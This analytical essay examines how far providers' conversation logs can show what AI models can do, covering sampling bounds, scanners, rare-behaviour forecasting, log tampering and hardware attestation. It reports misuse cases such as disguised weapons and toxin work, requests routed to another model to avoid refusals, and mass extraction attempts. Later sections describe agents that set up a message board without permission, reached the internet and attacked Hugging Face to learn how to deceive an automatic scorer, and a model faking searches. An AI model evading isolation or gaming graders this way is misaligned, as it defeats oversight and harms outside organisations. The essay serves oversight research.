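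Capabilities in biology and weapons engineering are much harder to judge from logs because the results appear in a laboratory or on a test range. The Yemeni group test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong, which is why Anthropic believes the test failed. If the rocket had flown well, the log might have ended with plausible code and no sign of whether it worked.

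Dubois and colleagues suggest looking for remarks such as "Thanks, that solved it" as signs that a chatbot has helped someone. These remarks narrow the search, but they only show that the user was satisfied at the time. Someone who has followed bad advice on growing a virus may not find out for weeks that the advice was bad.

Users can also hide what the task is. In another case from Anthropic's 2026 report, a researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. A virologist reading those conversations might be able to judge the quality of the work without knowing whether it concerned a dangerous toxin.

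The steps in the illustration are also related, because a user who disguises a request well enough to get past a filter has probably disguised it from the reviewer as well. If the reviewer searches the logs with the same classifier the provider uses as a filter, the search will miss the conversations that got through.

### How accurately software can read the logs

Nobody can read a billion conversations, so reviewers need software. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in how people use Claude. A model summarises features of each conversation, such as its topic. The system then groups similar summaries, a model titles and describes each group, and the system arranges the groups in a hierarchy from broad subjects to narrow ones. An analyst can browse this hierarchy without knowing in advance what to look for.

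In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At the same rate, a billion would cost about $490,000, which a regulator with a serious concern could afford.

But the 94% measures how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, which is easier than spotting one dangerous success. Tamkin and colleagues say that the system cannot prove the absence of a behaviour and is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. The lone trace in the illustration is such an example.

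Reviewers search logs for a chosen pattern using programs called scanners. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but missed many because models phrased their refusals differently. They then gave a language model written definitions of each kind of refusal and had it classify whole transcripts. They recommend making a language-model scanner cite the passage it relies on, because scanners sometimes report things that are not there. They also recommend checking a sample of the transcripts it did not flag to estimate how much it misses.

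Few published accuracy figures seem to exist for scanners that look for dangerous capabilities. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports some for detectors used to study people's hostility towards chatbots. The detectors were right in 88% of the cases they flagged as chatbot apologies, 77% of those flagged as refusals and only 18% of those flagged as hedged answers. Of 29 messages that neither of the study's two hostility detectors flagged, four turned out to be hostile. With so few messages, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 31%.

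False alarms are a serious problem when the target is rare. If a scanner wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000, it will flag about 100,000 of the billion in the illustration, and experts will have to find two full answers among them. A stricter scanner would flag fewer conversations but might miss those two.

### What logs do well

Logs are a good way to prove that a model has a capability. The espionage case Anthropic reported showed that Claude, with suitable software and some human direction, could carry out most of a real intrusion. This is more convincing than a benchmark score because the targets were real organisations with their own defences.

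A logged success also helps set the budget B in an absence claim. If someone has obtained a capability with certain resources, anyone who can match those resources can obtain it too. GTG-1002 relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that freely available frameworks now reproduce much of what such groups had built. Some tasks require even fewer resources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-generated ransomware.

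Reading many conversations together can reveal misuse that no single conversation would. Clio found a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and the company banned them. Anthropic also ran Clio after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, because its staff did not expect to think of every way people might abuse the feature.

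Reviewers' findings can then shape the next round of testing. While Anthropic's investigators were tracing groups that used Claude for weapons software, its testers built new evaluations of whether models can locate people from small pieces of information or engineer drones to hit a moving target. A regulator could likewise build a test from any worrying pattern in a provider's logs and run it on the strongest version of the model.

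Logs of the tests themselves can also show that a low score is due to faults in the test. Kirgis and colleagues examined a benchmark in which models act as airline customer-service agents. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty, with errors in the database, ambiguous instructions or answers that contradicted the airline's policy. When the researchers removed these tasks, the average share that models completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. A regulator relying on the first figure would have badly underestimated the models.

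### Do billions of users outdo a test team?

The best argument for relying on logs is that the public tries far more approaches than any test team could. Users have unusual ideas and plenty of time, and some have a financial motive. In one case described by Anthropic, an AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different trick to extract its private reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful tricks in a much larger campaign. Few official test teams would try 12,000 approaches to one problem, and Anthropic's logs recorded which ones had worked.

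If a model's logs show no successful examples of a task, that is evidence the model can't do it when many people want the task done, the safeguards allow it and the logs show whether each attempt worked. Programming meets all three conditions. Tamkin and colleagues found that web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of a million conversations with Claude. If a model could write a working web page, its logs would contain many examples, so their absence would be strong evidence that it could not. The same reasoning might support the modest claim that a model can't help amateurs hack, if its safeguards were weak and many criminals had tried. It would provide little evidence about what a well-funded team could do by fine-tuning the model or building better software around it.

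The number of users is a misleading guide to how often people attempt rarer and more dangerous tasks, because users mostly try the same things. The most common techniques among the 832 banned accounts hardly changed over the year that Guru and colleagues studied, so a billion conversations may include very few attempts at the task a regulator cares about.

The people most interested in that task may also take it to another model. Anthropic found a platform that gave virologists, some at military institutions, covert access to Claude. The platform's developers added a feature that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, and later wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Safeguards therefore reduce how many people ask as well as how many requests get through, and an inspector may no longer find even a refusal in Claude's logs.

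## How much can a sample of the logs rule out?

If an inspector reads a random sample of a provider's logs and finds no dangerous conversations, they can calculate how many the rest might contain. A conversation is dangerous here if the model gave a full, usable answer to a dangerous request. The simplest calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every dangerous conversation they read.

If p is the share of all conversations that are dangerous, the chance that one random conversation is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that n random conversations are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot reject solves the equation

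(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n.

For a clean sample of ten million conversations, the limit is 3 in ten million. If the provider holds a billion conversations, about 300 of them could still be dangerous. An inspector who wanted 99% confidence would have to allow for about 460. Reviewers would have to read ten times as many conversations to bring the 300 down to about 30.

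The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not how likely the model is to lack the capability. The capable model in the earlier example, which left about one recognisable trace in a billion conversations, would pass a check of ten million conversations 99 times in 100. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds that the capability is absent by only about 1.01.

### How many logs must reviewers read to catch a few cases?

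A regulator might instead ask how likely a sample is to catch at least one of a small number of dangerous conversations. If the logs contain k of them and reviewers read a random share f of the logs, the chance of missing every one is about (1 − f)^k. With ten dangerous conversations and a 1% sample, the chance of missing all ten is 0.99^10, or about 90%. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, reviewers would have to read about 26% of the logs, or 260 million conversations out of a billion.

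Reviewers also overlook some of the dangerous conversations they read. If they recognise a share r of them, the chance of missing every dangerous conversation in the logs rises to (1 − fr)^k. Reviewers who recognise half would have to read 52% of the logs to have the same 95% chance of finding at least one. The table shows how the required share of logs changes with the number of dangerous conversations.

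| Dangerous conversations in the logs | Share to read if reviewers recognise all | Share to read if reviewers recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Impossible |
| 2 | 78% | Impossible |
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

"Impossible" means that even reading every log would not give a 95% chance of recognising at least one dangerous conversation. If there are four and reviewers have a 50% chance of recognising each, there is a 6% chance that they miss them all. Imperfect reviewers also weaken the basic bound from 3/n to 3/(rn), where r is the share of dangerous conversations they recognise when they read them. At 50% recognition, the clean sample of ten million allows for up to 600 dangerous conversations instead of 300.

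### Measuring what reviewers miss

An inspector can estimate r by planting known examples among the logs and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 50 out of 100, r is probably between 40% and 60%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten dangerous conversations, they would have to read between 43% and 65% of the logs. The planted examples should be as well disguised as real ones, which is difficult because nobody has found the best-disguised real examples.

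Dubois and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the conversations that a scanner did not flag. This works well for common behaviours such as refusals but is almost useless for very rare ones. If experts read 10,000 of nearly a billion unflagged conversations and found nothing dangerous, the scanner could still have missed up to about 300,000 dangerous ones, according to the 3/n bound.

False alarms add to the work. A scanner that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations will flag 10,000 in a sample of ten million. At ten minutes each, one expert would need about a year to read them. The 26% sample would produce 260,000 false alarms, or about 26 years of work.

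Clio's low running cost suggests that software could scan all billion conversations, but at the same error rate, people would have to read a million false alarms. In practice, expert time therefore limits a log review more than computing does.

### Sampling conversations or sampling users

Dangerous conversations may come in clusters because someone who gets useful help is likely to return for more, and this affects how an inspector should draw the sample. If the billion conversations came from ten million users with 100 conversations each, the inspector could read either ten million random conversations or every conversation from 100,000 random users.

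If ten different users each had one dangerous conversation, sampling conversations and sampling users would each have about a 10% chance of catching at least one. If a single user had all ten, sampling conversations would still have about a 10% chance, but sampling users would have only a 1% chance, because the inspector would have to pick that one person.

A clean sample of users also supports a weaker claim about conversations. It puts an upper bound of about 300 on the number of users, out of ten million, who had any dangerous conversation. If every conversation those 300 users had was dangerous, the logs would contain 30,000 dangerous conversations.

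Sampling users lets reviewers read each person's whole history. They then have a chance of recognising a dangerous project split into harmless-looking parts, which a sample of single conversations would almost certainly miss. This assumes that each person uses one account, and someone trying to avoid notice may well use several.

A sensible compromise is to sample conversations at random and then open the full account history behind any that look even slightly suspicious. This keeps the better odds of finding a cluster and lets reviewers see how an account's conversations fit together, but it fails if every conversation looks entirely innocent on its own.

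If the inspector chooses conversations at random, clustering does not affect the 3/n bound on the logs themselves, but it makes predictions about future users less reliable. Ten million clean conversations from 1,000 heavy users are much weaker evidence of what other people might do than the same number from millions of users.

### Looking where danger is most likely

Inspectors can find more dangerous conversations with the same effort by reading the logs most likely to contain them. Suppose a filter picks out the 1% of logs that touch on subjects such as virology or hacking, and that this 1% contains 90% of the dangerous conversations. Inspectors who read all of it and recognise half of the dangerous conversations they read have a 45% chance of catching any given one. If there are ten, they will miss them all about 0.25% of the time. With a random sample of the same size, they would miss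 them all about 95% of the time.

The improvement depends on the assumption that the filter catches 90% of these requests. If users disguise them so well that only 10% end up in the selected logs, the chance of missing all ten rises from 0.25% to 60%. Finding nothing in the selected logs also puts no limit on how many such requests are in the other 990 million conversations, since nobody has looked at them.

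Inspectors can cover both groups by reading, say, five million of the selected conversations and five million random ones from the rest. If they find nothing dangerous in the random sample, the unselected conversations could still include about 600 dangerous ones, or about 1,200 if reviewers recognise only half. Targeting therefore makes it much easier to find a dangerous conversation but hardly helps to show that there are none.

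To estimate the overall rate from such a mixed sample, inspectors have to weight each case by how likely they were to select it, so they need to know those chances. In this example, each dangerous conversation found among the five million random ones would stand for 198 in the other 990 million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that searching for prompts that cause extreme failures can show where and how a model fails, but not how likely it is to fail in ordinary use.

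### Forecasting from near misses

The 3/n bound treats every harmless conversation alike, although some may have come much closer to a dangerous answer than others. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so a prompt that produced a refusal once might produce a dangerous answer on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this randomness to predict failures that had not yet occurred.

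A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one randomly generated answer to it shows the behaviour of interest. Testers can estimate this by running the same query many times. For one particular answer, they can calculate the probability directly from the probabilities the model gives each word in it. Either way, they need to run the model as well as read its logs.

The aim is to predict the highest elicitation probability among a large number of future queries from a much smaller test set. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

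ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then at the top end

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To find the score Q(n) that only one query in n exceeds, they set S equal to 1/n and solve:

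Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting back gives the forecast elicitation probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose, as an invented example, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. These probabilities are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Even if nobody has seen a dangerous answer, the forecast is then that the worst of 10,000 queries will elicit one about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

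Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each, a version of Claude without the usual safeguards wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the information. The researchers then compared forecasts from small sets of these queries with the actual results for much larger sets, using two Claude models and their base models.

Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes tested for misuse, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly a factor of 50, so the forecasts that missed must often have been far off. A simpler method that assumed the scores followed a normal distribution had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

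Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst misuse query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The researchers also tested whether instructions that give a model a role, such as health assistant, would make it choose to seek power or resist shutdown. In these multiple-choice tests, the method underestimated the risk about 22–24% of the time.

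Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, although a model could express the same information in many ways. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each query and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts also worked in this test, correctly predicting 75% of the cases in which every test query succeeded less than half the time but a query in the larger set succeeded more than half the time.

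Jones and colleagues also forecast the total risk from many unlikely successes. If query i has elicitation probability p_i and each query gets one answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

The chance that at least one query elicits a dangerous capability can be high even if no single query works reliably. If a million different queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. A regulator who looked only for a prompt that worked reliably would miss this risk.

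The forecasts assume that future queries will come from the same mix as the test queries. The researchers did not test attackers who change their approach after failing. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from ten thousand test queries to a billion would be a hundred-thousandfold increase.

### Forecasts on real prompts

Later work suggests that assuming a stable mix is a serious weakness. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts to ChatGPT that the WildChat dataset had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050,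 and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

The forecast has three sources of error. Random noise usually makes it too high. If the top scores do not follow a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If future use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, the forecast is too low. In one of the researchers' experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, but a set of 891 usually contained at least one.

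Rare kinds of prompt are probably the biggest problem for a regulator, because a skilled attacker is likely to use one. If the model's scores on common prompts reveal little about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common prompts can forecast the rare scores well. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model to make its failures easier to predict, which reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a password-guessing game. An inspector could not use this method to assess a model already in service, because fine-tuning would produce a different model. The method is also unproven on the most capable models, since the largest language model they trained had 8 billion weights.

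### Making rare answers easier to count

Other researchers have reduced the compute needed to measure elicitation probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing how misleading a single answer can be. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get past the safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it generated 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%.

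Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled answers from the altered model, and then corrected for the change. If the altered model gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as one-thousandth of an appearance. If that answer appeared 50 times in 500 attempts, the researchers would estimate that the original model gives it once in 10,000 attempts. The method matched the results of plain repetition with 10–20 times fewer attempts.

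The altered model has to produce all the kinds of harmful answer that the original can. If it rarely produces one of them, the estimate may drop sharply or vary widely, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Angell and colleagues also relied on another language model to judge which answers were harmful, and such judges make mistakes. Their method needs the model's weights, so an inspector with black-box access could not use it.

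Two newer methods need less preparation or access. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that repeatedly pauses a batch of half-written answers and uses more of the remaining computation on the informative ones. It doesn't require training a second model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimates how likely rare behaviours are across a defined range of prompts, using only the model's inputs and outputs.

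More accurate elicitation probabilities can also improve forecasts. Angell and colleagues used theirs to predict the worst results on reworded requests they had held back, and the predictions matched the actual results well. But the test and held-back requests were rewordings of the same 309 originals, which made this much easier than predicting what new users will ask.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

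Logs from an earlier model can also help predict how often its successor will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations and replaces the old model's last answer with one written by the new model. Another model then checks the new answers for misbehaviour. An inspector could use the same method on a model that has no logs of its own yet.

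The researchers calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their check of about 700,000 answers to detect it reliably. They assumed that the check would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times, rather than that reviewers would notice a single example. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, with a 5% chance of missing any of them. Under these assumptions, the check could rule out only behaviours that occur in at least 0.00286% of answers, or about 28,600 in a billion. The simple 3/n bound would have given about 4,300 in a billion. The more cautious calculation still assumes that the check never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

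OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, although the largest errors were about ten times greater. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service, which they expect they can fix.

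The sample also left out OpenAI's business customers, programs that use the model through an API, and the company's coding agent. Someone building an attack framework would probably use the API or the coding agent, so inspectors could learn little about that person from this sample, even if its result were perfect. Any bound from a log sample applies only to the kinds of use included in the sample.

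Regulators without access to a provider's logs could replay public conversations instead. When the researchers used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates are accurate enough to give a rough idea of how often common misbehaviour occurs, but 100,000 conversations are far too few to detect a one-in-a-million failure.

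### Past use and future users

All these methods estimate how often something happens when people use a model much as they have in the past. For some questions, that is what a regulator needs to know. For example, a large random sample gives a useful estimate of how often a chatbot misleads its ordinary customers, as long as the customers and the product stay roughly the same.

A claim that a model lacks a capability is about the best result anyone could get within a given budget, so the average result across past users can be almost irrelevant. Small changes in a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Logs containing only the original wording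 would not have shown this increase.

New tools can make an even bigger difference. Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may not reveal the risks of giving a model new abilities to act, such as access to more software. Weighting the sample towards risky conversations would not help in that case, or if an attacker built a framework that nobody had used before. A regulator might correctly conclude that no more than 300 of the past billion conversations were dangerous, yet the first person to use the new framework could get the same model to do the dangerous task every time.

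## How can an inspector know that the logs are complete and true?

If an inspector finds no dangerous conversations in a sample, that limits how many there could be only among the records the inspector could draw from. It does not cover conversations that the provider never stored, has deleted or has altered. Those conversations are unlikely to be a random selection, because someone with a dangerous project has good reason to choose a service that keeps no records.

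### Uses that leave no log with the provider

Business customers can often use a model without the provider storing anything. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company promises eligible API customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI also offers a less strict arrangement that keeps customers' text out of its abuse-monitoring logs, with rare exceptions for images and files. Customers need approval for either arrangement and must then ensure that their users follow OpenAI's rules. The only full record of a conversation may therefore be the customer's, if the customer keeps one.

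OpenAI's software still checks these requests for misuse individually. In August 2026 the company began testing a system that looks for patterns across related requests. The system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, and the company would still keep none of the content, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). An inspector could count these signals but could not read the conversations behind them to see whether the model's advice would have worked.

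Anthropic began with the opposite policy for its strongest models. Under its June 2026 terms, it kept prompts and answers for at least 30 days and refused zero retention, even to customers who reached the models through another company's cloud. Customers objected, and in September it announced a replacement. Despite its title, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes privacy protections that customers will get "eventually". Later terms from Anthropic still apply standard retention to the Fable models. From autumn 2026, the company is phasing in an option for customers to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. An inspector might then have to ask hundreds of customers for records that one provider used to hold.

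If a provider deletes all conversations after 30 days, an inspector who arrives at the end of the year can read only about 8% of that year's.

Cloud companies also resell models, and the records may stay with the reseller. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers use certain models, including Claude Fable 5, only if they agree to have their data retained and shared with the model's provider. If a provider does not require this, an inspector at the provider's offices may find no records of what the reseller's customers did.

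Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model on their own machines, and the developer receives no logs and cannot add logging later. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and METR (2025) reviewed the method. When weights are public, tests like these have to replace most of the evidence that logs might have provided.

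Providers also use their models for research, testing and writing code. They may record this use in separate systems, so an inspector has to know that those records exist, and someone has to understand them. In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI describes several earlier warnings. In May 2026, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. An outage on 4 July led responders to a serious break-in by agents, and they blocked that route before testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI still did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after it had ended.

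### When a court ordered OpenAI to keep its logs

Privacy law creates another gap in the logs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it and lets people ask for its deletion, subject to exceptions. Chatbot conversations contain a lot of personal data, so a provider that kept all of them for inspectors could break the law or its own promises.

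This conflict reached court in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, in which the newspaper wanted ChatGPT's records as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted and data that privacy laws might require it to remove. OpenAI had normally erased chats within 30 days of users deleting them. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention contracts.

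OpenAI objected that the order made it break its commitments to users. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June, but the parties later agreed to end the duty, and Wang approved the agreement in October. As of 26 September, OpenAI could resume deleting new chats, but it had to keep what it had already saved and records from certain accounts the newspaper had flagged.

In a separate dispute, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a random sample of 20 million chats after removing details that identified users. OpenAI wanted instead to search the sample and supply only the relevant conversations. Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

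The case shows that an authority can stop a provider deleting its logs and obtain a very large sample of them. If inspectors with perfect judgement found nothing dangerous in 20 million random chats, they could put an upper bound of about 1.5 in ten million on the dangerous share. But the general preservation duty lasted less than five months and never applied to zero-retention customers. A regulator would also find it harder than a litigant to justify keeping millions of private chats to look for a danger that may not exist. It could reasonably ask for less, such as a random 1% of conversations plus the full history of accounts that the provider's filters had flagged.

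### Showing that nobody changed the log later

Once a provider has stored a conversation, an inspector can use cryptography to check that nobody has altered it. A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, called its hash. Changing one letter produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. A provider can use hashes to chain its log entries together:

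h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry, h_{i−1} is the previous hash, and H is the hash function. Each hash depends on every earlier entry.

1. The provider adds each new entry to the end of the log and computes the next hash.
2. Every hour, say, it sends the latest hash to the regulator, who stores it.
3. When an inspector later obtains the log, they compute the whole chain again.
4. They compare the results with the hashes that the regulator stored.

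If anyone has changed, removed or inserted an entry since the provider sent the hash that covers it, the comparison fails. The provider must send the hashes to someone outside the company, because if it held the only copy, it could rewrite the log and compute a new chain to match. If it sends a hash every hour, it has at most an hour to rewrite an entry this way.

Recomputing a chain of a billion entries is a slow way to check one of them. A tree of hashes avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, and so on until one hash remains. An inspector can then use about 30 hashes to confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a billion. Certificate Transparency, the public system that records websites' security certificates, uses trees of this kind.

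A provider can also delete a conversation for privacy reasons without breaking the chain, if the chain contains a hash of each conversation instead of its text. The provider mixes a random number into each hash so that nobody can recover a short message by guessing. After the provider deletes the text and the random number, the inspector can still see that a conversation existed. If the provider has deleted 50 million texts out of a billion, the inspector knows how many are missing, but a clean sample is evidence only about the other 950 million.

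Hash chains preserve whatever entries the provider writes, so they do not show that it wrote one for every conversation or that the entries were accurate when it wrote them.

### Looking for conversations that nobody recorded

To find missing entries, an inspector has to compare the log with other records of the same activity, most obviously bills. API providers charge by the token (a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes), so an inspector can add up each customer's logged tokens and easily see whether the total matches the invoice. But free users and the provider's own staff do not receive invoices, and a company willing to omit log entries could also omit invoices. Records that other organisations hold, such as a cloud company's usage reports or the customers' own accounts, are harder for the provider to falsify.

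Computing records cover everyone who uses the model, including the provider's staff. An inspector can estimate how many tokens the provider's processors could have handled and compare this with the log. The estimate is rough because output depends on the length of each conversation and how many conversations the processors handle at once. Suppose the processors should have handled 500 billion tokens in a month, give or take 10%, and the log contains 480 billion. The shortfall of 20 billion is well within the margin of error, but it would be enough for 4,000 agent runs of five million tokens each. This comparison could expose a provider that logged only half its traffic, but it would almost certainly miss one dangerous project.

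Inspectors can also test the log by opening ordinary accounts, sending requests at unpredictable times, and later checking that each request was recorded. If 300 requests all appear, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the provider leaves at most 1% of similar requests out of the log. The inspectors would still miss a logging exemption for one important customer, or an internal system that outsiders cannot use.

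### Re-running a sample of requests

A provider could replace a dangerous answer in the logs with a harmless one. To check for this, an inspector can rerun a sample of logged requests on a trusted copy of the model and compare its answers with the logged ones.

Rerunning a model may not reproduce the logged answer exactly, because models generate text partly at random and small rounding differences between processors can change the result even when the random choices are the same. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by recording the seed, the number that determines the random choices. The checker feeds the logged answer into the trusted model and, at each position, measures how far the logged token is from the one the trusted model would have picked with the same seed. Honest runs produce occasional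 small differences, and altered runs produce more or larger ones.

The researchers tested whether this would reveal a provider that had quietly reduced the precision of the weights to four bits per number to save money. With 300 tokens of output, the method separated honest from altered runs with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A second version, which also compares compressed copies of the model's internal activations, needed only two tokens. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, likewise stored a compact fingerprint of the activations and reported no errors in detecting changes to the model, the prompt or the precision. Storage is not much of an obstacle, since their fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with about 262 kilobytes for the uncompressed activations in their example model.

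These results are encouraging, but they come from experiments with openly available models, where the checker already had a copy of the correct weights. A regulator would need the same from the provider, plus the seed, settings and exact model version for each request. (Making sure that the trusted copy is the model the public uses is a separate problem.)

As with the search for dangerous conversations, a random 1% sample will almost certainly include at least one forged answer if there are 1,000 of them, but will probably include none if there are only ten.

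A provider could also evade this check by replacing both the dangerous request and the answer. If it runs the model on a harmless question and logs the real result, the trusted copy's answer will match the log. To discover the substitution, the inspector would need a hash that the provider had deposited earlier or the customer's own copy of the conversation. For agents, re-running checks the model's output but not the results that outside programs sent back to it.

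### Getting the hardware to confirm what it runs

Hardware attestation can help show that a machine logs every answer it gives. Some manufacturers install a secret key in their processors. When a server starts, its processor hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with this key. An inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of a program they have examined. If that program always writes a log entry before releasing an answer, and sends the entry to storage that the operator cannot change, the machine should give no unlogged answers while running that program.

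Attestation applies only to the machines that take part. A provider could run another copy of the weights on an ordinary server and show the inspector only the approved machines. To rule this out, the provider would have to encrypt the weights so that only approved machines could decrypt them, and the inspector would need evidence that no unencrypted copy remained. Most developers would find this difficult, because researchers copy and modify weights all the time.

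Somebody with physical access to a server may also be able to fake an attestation. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. They showed that the keys let them forge attestations and undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI processors. The company under inspection normally owns or rents the servers, so it is often best placed to carry out such an attack. Seals, cameras and surprise visits would make the attack riskier for the company.

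### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

An inspection of OpenAI's records in the summer of 2026 ran into many of these problems. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three outsiders study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and could read the logs only there.

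Their main sources were about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of a message board that the agents set up without permission. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart while they attempted hacking tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

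The records also changed the explanation of the attack. Before the investigation, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that the agents attacked to steal the test answers. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

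#### How the choice of transcripts affected the findings

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for keywords connected with the break-in, such as Hugging Face's websites. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that had written it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

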